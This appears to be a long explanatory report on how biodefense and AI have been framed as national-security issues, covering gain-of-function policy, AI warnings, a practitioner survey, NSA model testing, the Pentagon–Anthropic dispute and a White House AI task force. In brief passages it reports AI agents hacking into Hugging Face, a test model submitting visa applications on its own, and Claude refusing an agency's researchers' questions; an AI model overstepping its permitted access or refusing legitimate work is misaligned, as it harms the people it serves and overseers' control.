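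The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that Ivins had acted alone. Its scientists had traced the spores genetically to a flask in his care. He had worked unusual night hours shortly before each mailing and could not explain them convincingly. Prosecutors suggested that he had wanted to rescue a troubled anthrax vaccine programme.

No court tested this evidence. More than a hundred people had access to spores from the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the material without anyone noticing. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not prove where the spores had come from. In 2014 the GAO criticized the FBI's scientific methods, though it did not say whether the bureau had identified the right person.

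If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in American history came from inside the country's biodefense programme, and the government responded by greatly increasing the number of people who worked with dangerous germs. Ebright and other critics used this to argue against building more laboratories. Supporters could reply that the new background checks would catch people like Ivins, who had a history of mental illness that the Army had failed to act on. If the FBI was wrong, critics lose their best example of a dangerous insider, but the spores still very probably came from a laboratory's stock, because they belonged to a strain that researchers used.

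### Limits on risky research

The strictest US limits on biological research came more than a decade after the 2001 anthrax letters, and accidents did more to prompt them than fear of terrorists did. The limits apply to *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists give a germ new or stronger abilities, for instance to learn whether it could start a pandemic.

In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review because others might misuse the results. The government then created an advisory board under NIH, with about $1 million a year. In 2011 the board considered two NIH-funded studies by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Both scientists had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The board first asked journals to leave out details, then changed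 its mind the following spring. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year and then resumed it.

In the summer of 2014 the CDC revealed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. That October the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more harmful or easier to spread. The pause interrupted about 20 projects, some of which soon received exemptions. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review for such proposals, but only a handful of projects went through it.

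The 2014 pause was a real but narrow and temporary restraint. Officials justified it mostly in what securitization scholars would call risk-based terms. They wanted time to weigh the benefits of the research against the chance of an accident, and they named no enemy. They could act fairly easily because NIH paid for most of the work and could stop paying.

The COVID-19 pandemic made the subject partisan. President Donald Trump and several of his health officials blamed a laboratory in Wuhan that had received some American money, though nobody has proved where the virus came from. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed an executive order that many news outlets described as a ban on gain-of-function research. *Gain-of-Function Is Back* (Renz, 2026), a lawyer's polemic against the policy, goes through the order clause by clause and shows that this description was too simple. The order ended federal funding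 for dangerous experiments in China, other "countries of concern", and countries with poor oversight. Inside the United States, it only suspended funding for such experiments until officials had written a new policy.

The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write that policy with the president's national security adviser, but the office took more than fourteen months. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy, which NIH released on 28 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" anywhere. An experiment is banned if it aims to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of several listed outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily, and if serious harm to society could follow. Projects that only might fit this description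 can still receive money after review by their institution, the funding agency and an independent body. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Readers disagreed about how much the government had stopped. CIDRAP's headline, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, presented the research as stopped, whereas Renz argues that the new reviews exist so that it can continue. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of such experiments, was more pleased. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he interprets the policy as prohibiting work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, re-creating the 1918 influenza virus, and creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules would be reversed versions of those in natural life. He also notes that the policy does not list the countries,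 institutions or people "of concern".

Wain-Hobson's reading of the main prohibition seems closer to the text than Renz's, but its effect depends heavily on who decides whether a project is "dangerous" or only "potentially" dangerous. Agencies have 120 days to issue detailed guidance, so the practical limits were still unsettled in early October 2026.

The policy mixes the two kinds of framing. Its stated justification is the "greatest risk" to national security, and its foreign restrictions treat some countries as adversaries. Most of its domestic rules, such as training, certificates and reviews of risks and benefits, are ordinary precautions. It also covers research in all federal agencies, so it formally limits security institutions as well as universities. Officials have presented giving something up as good for American security, as they did with Nixon's decision in 1969. But Nixon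 could order the Army to destroy a known stock of weapons, while this policy requires thousands of researchers and committees to recognize a dangerous experiment before anyone does it.

### What the country got for its money

Defenders of the programme think critics pay too much attention to its origin. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes sixteen years of support from both parties for defences against natural epidemics and accidents as well as attacks. Sell and Watson calculated that 88 percent of the civilian biodefense budget proposed for 2014 would pay for programmes with other uses too. They worked at the successor to the centre that ran Dark Winter, so they had some interest in showing that biodefense was good value. But readers can check their classification, and it seems reasonable for hospital planning or research on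 immunity.

The medicines are the clearest achievement. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, a study of how drugs became part of security policy, reports that BioShield had added 11 new products to the national stockpile within about a decade, with 80 more in development, though people still debated the programme's success. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a civilian office in the health department, to support products that drug companies would not develop alone. BARDA later funded treatments for ordinary infections too. It awarded $959 million to develop antibiotics between 2010 and 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*.

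Several biodefense products proved useful against natural outbreaks. NIAID, BARDA and the Army supported research on Ebola for years when few companies wanted to, and that research led to a vaccine and two antibody treatments. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, doctors used a vaccine that the government had paid to develop as a safer defence against smallpox. But the government had let most of its doses expire, and clinics ran short that summer.

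COVID-19 gave defenders of biodefense their most important example. Scientists at NIAID and Moderna designed a vaccine within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence. BARDA paid for much of the development and manufacturing, and regulators first authorized the vaccines under emergency powers that began with the BioShield Act. Biodefense programmes deserve only part of the credit, since NIAID had set up its vaccine centre in the 1990s to work on HIV. The armed forces also became involved again. An Army general managed the vaccine programme's operations, and the Defense Department handled many of its contracts.

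The pandemic also supported the microbiologists' warning about priorities. In 2021 the New York Times reported that for much of the previous decade the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's budget on Emergent's anthrax vaccine. Meanwhile, officials had failed to replace most of the masks handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and in the spring of 2020 hospital staff were reusing masks.

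General public health had been losing money for years by then. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes the rise in spending on state and local laboratories after 2001 as brief. Sell and Watson found that the administration's 2014 budget proposal included 30 percent less for state and local preparedness than the government had spent in 2002, and 46 percent less for hospital preparedness than in 2006. Homeland Security's BioWatch, a network of air samplers that test for germs in large cities, would still have received $91 million. It had never detected an attack but had raised dozens of false alarms.

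## Who presents AI as a national-security threat, and what do they ask for?

Many of the people who warn governments about AI also build it or invest in it. They disagree about whether the main danger is a rival country or the technology itself. Since 2021 they have asked for measures ranging from a crash programme to a ban.

### Warnings about a rival

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to compete in AI and that China could overtake it within ten years. It asked Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025. The commission finished its work twenty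 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It worried mostly about AI improving weapons, surveillance and hacking, and much less about AI that might become more intelligent than people.

By 2024 some writers thought such machines were close. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the spring, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the United States had to develop *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person, before China did.

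In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The commission suggested long-term contracts for AI, cloud-computing and data-centre companies, so much of the money would have gone to firms already in those industries.

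### Warnings on behalf of humanity

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading researchers as well as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement proposed no specific measures. This made it easy to sign, because people who wanted a treaty and people who wanted a Manhattan Project could both agree with it, but it also let governments decide what giving AI priority would involve.

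*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes two later and more specific appeals, both from the autumn of 2025. The Global Call for AI Red Lines has drawn more than 300 signatories, who seek a binding international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

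Some people have issued both kinds of warning. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and in March 2025 he, Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is about how states can protect themselves. Hatz (2025) summarizes its three parts in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Rival powers would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence, because each could attack the computing facilities the others needed. The United States would use AI to become more competitive. Governments would keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by guarding chips and *model weights*, the numbers a trained AI system runs on.

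If the deterrence worked, it would restrain superintelligence, so this is an unusual national-security argument in that it favors going slowly. But it would also give military hackers a permanent mission, and it would work only if each side believed that the other could carry out its threat.

### The appeals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warns that AI could then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it.

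The signatories of an open letter by frontier lab employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives a plausible reason why companies would ask a government to help restrain them, which is that any company that slowed down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage.

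Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 23 September the two men briefed the UN Security Council and warned that AI could be a risk to all, the Associated Press reported. The council was a sensible audience because its permanent members include the United States and China, which would both have to agree to a worldwide limit on AI.

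That summer, Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Willison, 2026). In the company's own statement, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. He called for a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

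Amodei's wish for everyone to slow down is consistent with his wish for authoritarian governments to stay behind, but a Chinese official who read both statements might suspect that a slowdown was meant to preserve the American lead. Hatz cites Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues, who similarly concluded from the Baruch Plan of 1946 that a proposal locking in one country's technological advantage will not look fair to its rivals.

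The main statements compare as follows.

| Statement | What is in danger | Where the danger comes from | What the authors want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on AI (2021) | The United States | China overtaking it in AI | More research money, and armed forces that use AI widely |
| Extinction statement (2023) | Humanity | AI | A "global priority", with no specific measure |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | The United States and its allies | China reaching superintelligence first | Much stricter security and a government-led project |
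| US-China commission (2024) | The United States | China reaching AGI first | A programme like the Manhattan Project |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | States, mainly the United States | Rivals seeking dominance, and rogue actors | Deterrence, competitiveness and non-proliferation |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Humanity | Superintelligence | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe |
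| Appeals to pace AI (2026) | People everywhere | AI research outrunning human control | Tools for slowing down, outside evaluators and international cooperation |

People who warn about rivals mostly ask for programmes, which would bring money or new duties to security institutions and their contractors, while those who warn on humanity's behalf mostly ask for limits. Because a ban creates few jobs, limits have fewer natural supporters in Washington.

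### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued in detail that a state should take charge of AI. He began by forecasting that AI systems might be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade's progress in a year and produce superintelligence soon afterwards.

He expected superintelligence to decide wars. A country that had it even a year or two before its rivals might be able to disable their existing weapons and design new ones they could not defend against. He therefore saw a Chinese lead as a threat to the survival of the United States and other democracies.

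He thought the American lead was unsafe because AI companies guarded their secrets little better than ordinary start-ups. A spy who copied a model's weights could save China years of work. He wrote that he worried most that China or another adversary would steal an automated AI researcher just before progress exploded.

This is why he wanted the state involved. He argued that a private company cannot defend itself against a determined foreign intelligence service, and that nobody should want a chief executive to command such a powerful weapon. He predicted that the government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably in partnership with the companies.

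Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead would make AI safer. If two countries are nearly level, neither can stop for a few months to fix a dangerous system without falling behind, but a country that is well ahead can. He wanted the United States, once its victory was assured, to offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits.

Some of this has held up well. By July 2026 AI companies were saying that they might be close to automating AI research, as he had forecast, although they have commercial reasons to say so. His view that a close race is dangerous also has some theoretical support. Hatz reports that Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, using a model of technology races, found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched. In the same model, safety work could increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

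The argument's weakest claim may be that strict security would preserve a long lead. Hatz also describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the atomic bomb. Ord concluded from the success of Soviet spies that an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close enough behind to leave very little time for safety research.

Aschenbrenner could answer that worse security would leave even less time. Stolen plans also did not give the Soviet Union the factories it needed to build a bomb, and a stolen model is much less useful without enough chips to run it. The disagreement is partly about how much of an AI lead is knowledge and how much is equipment.

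Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the subject. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that he founded an AI investment firm. He may profit if governments and companies spend as heavily on AI as he expects, though this doesn't make him wrong.

### Does the warning create the race?

Critics who use Sears's theory think Aschenbrenner's essay makes the dangerous future it describes more likely. One critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay, six of "humanity" and seven of "existential". Three of the uses of "existential" are about a race with China, and only one is clearly about the risk that AI poses to everyone.

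The critics argue that he presents a choice as if it were a fact, and that officials who believe the country must get superintelligence first to survive will race even if no rival is close behind. The Manhattan Project gives this argument some support, because fear of a German bomb kept American scientists working urgently for more than two years after the German effort had foundered.

A race might also defeat Aschenbrenner's own plan, which is for the United States to use its lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Officials who have been told for years that coming second would be disastrous may not believe the lead is large enough to allow this, and their agencies will have little reason to tell them it is.

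Critics also complain that he is pessimistic about cooperation with China but optimistic that racing will not lead to nuclear war. If superintelligence is as decisive as he says, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States gets it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention that a country might strike its rival's data centres for this reason.

Other readers reply that military and commercial interests matter at least as much as essays do, and the dates support this view. The Commission on AI described a contest with China three years before Aschenbrenner did, and the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. The US-China commission made its recommendation five months after his essay appeared, but the timing is weak evidence that he caused it.

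Competition between American companies supports the reply even more strongly. Axios describes laboratories that fear losing to one another, which would give them a reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

The reply seems right about why the race exists, but it does not refute the criticism. Congress could slow a race between American companies by passing a law that applied to all of them, but it cannot bind China. Officials who describe the same race as a contest for national survival therefore make this obvious remedy look like surrender. Even if such rhetoric did not start the race, it can affect which ways of stopping it a government will consider.

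### What researchers have learned from the texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells measured how Americans present AI as a security issue in 25 texts they selected from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, CNN and the New York Times. They labeled passages with 30 themes and counted how often each theme appeared and which ones appeared together. They applied the label "security" 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times, "militarization" 575 times and "threat" 383 times.

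"Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times but with "threat" only seven times. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. Writers thus tend to discuss rules when they describe AI as a risk and armed forces when they describe an enemy.

Government bodies differed widely. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20 percent of the codes and "militarization" less than 2 percent. In a report by the Commission on AI, regulation made up about 3 percent and militarization about 11 percent, and the text mentioned China 696 times. (The article cites this as the commission's 2019 interim report, not its final report.) Most of the scientific organizations wrote about danger to humanity as a whole. Aschenbrenner and Project 2025, a policy programme by conservative think tanks, were exceptions.

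Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that an institution's mandate influences how it describes AI, which is plausible. They also note that most threat-based government texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most risk-based ones from Joe Biden's, but they consider this evidence inconclusive. With so few texts, nobody could separate the effect of the institution from that of the president.

Their method also has larger limits. They searched government websites for documents that discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so they were bound to find plenty of security language and cannot say how common that language is in American policy generally.

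The type of document also affects how it is coded. "Militarization" made up 44 percent of the codes in a report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs legislators. But the report's subject was AI and national security, and a neutral summary of military AI would score highly on that code whatever its author thought. Similarly, an executive order contains rules for agencies because that is its purpose.

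Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They moved a window 15 words wide through each set of texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair of terms by how much more often the two appeared together than chance would predict:

score = log [ p(a and b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ] ÷ −log p(a and b)

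Here p(a) is the share of windows that contain term a, and p(a and b) is the share that contain both a and b. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

In the European texts, "safety" was most closely tied to "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts, it was closest to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words but regulate different things. The EU certifies products, the United States tries to make systems work reliably in each sector, and China manages online services to protect social order.

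The European result rests on a lot of text, because "health" appeared in 975 windows. The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appeared in only 15 windows, which is what a single use of a word would produce if the window moved one word at a time. The published scores also imply that the American texts supplied only about 2,000 windows, compared with more than 7,000 for the European ones.

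Guo and Zhang start from the view that all three governments have securitized AI, but their American results fit this view poorly. The most connected terms in the American network include "risk", "privacy" and "automated system", the most influential include "education", "employment" and "finance", and none of these six refers to an enemy or an emergency.

They also go too far in arguing that governments that define AI differently cannot be competing over one asset. Two countries can write unrelated rules for chatbots and still compete for the same chips.

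Counting words is useful for identifying securitizing moves, but it cannot show whether an audience believed the words or whether anyone received a budget. It also misses what company executives and officials say to one another in private. Establishing which moves succeeded requires other evidence.

### What the audience believes

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer some evidence about one important audience, people who work on national security. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, and almost half of that group had worked in the Defense Department.

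The survey's sample is not representative, because the institute found respondents through its professional networks and their recommendations. About a third of the 350 people it invited took part, and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to accept. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence, supported the survey. The survey also ended just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Tkeshelashvili, whom Mauro (2026) quotes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

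When respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to American security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next, at 51 percent. Thirty-nine percent chose the gradual surrender of human control to AI systems, and the same share chose weaknesses in those systems' cybersecurity. Respondents therefore accepted much of the national-security case but also recognized dangers that do not depend on an enemy.

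They were less enthusiastic about racing. Only 29 percent leaned towards speed over safety, while 32 percent leaned towards safety and 38 percent wanted a balance. When choosing which kind of AI system to prioritize, only 10 percent picked systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind that Aschenbrenner and the US-China commission wanted the country to build first.

In written answers, several respondents said they preferred information-sharing between government and industry over a "Manhattan Project" model, which they thought would make the government more dependent on a few firms. Others complained that officials could not test AI systems independently and had to rely on what companies told them. Like Aschenbrenner, these respondents thought the state lacked capacity, but they wanted it to be able to check AI systems rather than run a programme to build them.

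Sixty-one percent of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. But respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the survey's listed ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. They may want agreements but expect them to be weak, as people might with the Biological Weapons Convention.

The institute has publicized one finding more strongly than the numbers justify. It reports that 61 percent of those who answered both relevant questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both, so the figure represents about 34 people, less than a third of the whole sample. Nine of them placed the risk in the same range as their limit rather than above it. The report's foreword nevertheless attributes this view to a majority of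 respondents.

Something similar happened at the launch event. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate of that probability was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Even a median of 33 percent is alarming, but a legislator who heard only the remark would think the experts agreed.

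The survey also cannot show what the government will do, because its respondents do not necessarily set policy. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 is much less cautious than most respondents were. It says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend.

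## Which institutions have gained control over AI, and whose money pays for it?

Private companies paid to develop the leading AI models, and in December 2026 they still decided what to build next. The American government owned none of these models, whereas in 1945 it had owned the atomic bomb, the factories that made it and the patents on its contractors' work. But security institutions had gained several ways to influence the companies, such as testing their models in secret, banning a supplier from military systems and collecting reports of accidents.

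### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

Biden's executive order of October 2023 mostly used the language of risk, but its strongest provision relied on a defence law. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War, allows a president to demand information from industry for national defence. Biden used it to make developers of the largest AI models tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they guarded the models' weights and what their safety tests had found. So a civilian department gained compulsory powers from a national-security law. The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes as a signal that he wanted lighter regulation.

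In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but accompanying rules barred some uses, such as taking people out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would run classified tests of the models' hacking ability.

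In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than on bias or free speech. That June the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to study demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both institutes stayed in civilian departments, so the changes affected what they studied more than who controlled them.

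The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, gave a larger role to the Energy Department, which runs weapons laboratories and inherited Los Alamos from the Atomic Energy Commission. The department was to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, working with private firms. Trump's order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, sent representatives to a meeting about it that December. The US-China commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI a year before the order, but the timing alone does not show that Trump was following its advice, and the Genesis Mission is about using AI in science rather than reaching AGI first.

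On 2 June 2026 Trump gave the NSA a more direct role in AI. Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and whether to let officials help select those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

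*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, describes Trump's executive order as a scaled-back version of a draft he was due to sign on 21 May. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had raised concerns. Although the order is described as voluntary, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, says it creates "significant institutional architecture" and calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release.

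The government had less legal power over AI companies than in 2023, but a security agency held more of what remained. Biden's order required companies to report to the Commerce Department, whereas Trump's allowed them to ignore the NSA. The NSA was a practical choice because few civilian offices know as much about hacking. But if the tests are secret, outside researchers cannot check whether the agency has set a sensible threshold. An opinion writer in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, asks how much technical judgement a republic should "outsource to its security bureaucracy".

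### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had worked closely with the armed forces before it fell out with them. In June 2024 it said it was the first AI company to put advanced models on classified government networks. In July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Anthropic's Claude models.

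The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable to run them, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk" and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. He formally did so on 3 March, under two laws that let officials exclude suppliers who might endanger government systems. By Floyd's standard this was probably an extraordinary measure, because Hegseth used existing security powers on a new kind of problem, a dispute with an American company over contract terms.

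Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached different conclusions.

| | Federal district court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Decision | For Anthropic, on 27 August | For the government, on 25 September, by two votes to one |
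| Main reason | The law requires a bad motive, and the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views | The law requires only a reasonable concern about national security |
| Effect | Contractors may do other business with Anthropic | The Pentagon may remove Anthropic's products from its systems and supply chain |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She did not force the Pentagon to keep Anthropic as a supplier. The Pentagon could still decide that Anthropic's restrictions made Claude the wrong choice and buy from someone else (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

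The main question in the Washington case was whether Anthropic's motives mattered. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes one judge at the May hearing: "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness". The majority decided that the law did not require maliciousness. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarizes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

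That fear is reasonable, but it is a reason to change suppliers, and the Pentagon had already found others. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as most software suppliers can.

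In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion four days before the formal determination and had found the reasons afterwards. They also warned that companies would hesitate to set any safeguard that the Pentagon might dislike. The designation was still in force in mid-November.

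### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force of officials who already have other jobs. The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. He had promised a force modelled on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but the Space Force is an armed service with its own troops and budget.

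Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies. Clayton spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and once ran the agency that regulates American stock markets. He has no background in the technology industry. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

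Trump gave the task force the job of ensuring that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. He also said it would protect Americans' interests, but he had previously called fears about AI a "hoax", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). In securitization theory's terms, he had accepted the claim that a rival might win but rejected the claim that AI itself might endanger everyone.

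The task force's first action nevertheless concerned an accident. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told AI companies to report such behaviour and correct it at once, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

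On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027 (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's own report to Trump will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members.

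The four leaders divided the work, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Kupor's committee handles critical infrastructure and Ferguson's handles law enforcement. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, handle the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. Michael's committee will design how companies warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues".

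A Pentagon official is therefore designing the system for reporting accidents at commercial AI companies to the government. This may matter more than who chairs the meetings, because whoever receives the reports first can decide which are urgent and which are secret. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because Michael wrote a memo during the supply-chain dispute saying that the company had a bad motive and could not be trusted.

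It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that ignored it. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against wrongdoing. One question in the reported charter is whether the law should require companies to report breaches, which implies that federal law now requires this only partly, if at all. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, and the White House has not disclosed a budget. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the project had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

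The Super Intelligence Force came three weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing AI, but the year's warnings were not the only possible cause. It also followed several hacking incidents and came a month before an election in which voters were angry about data centres. Competition with China gave Trump another reason to act, and his description of the task force's purpose fits that reason better than it fits Amodei's.

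### An accord, prosecutors and a new name

Six companies signed the voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding": Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop the systems from hacking into others.

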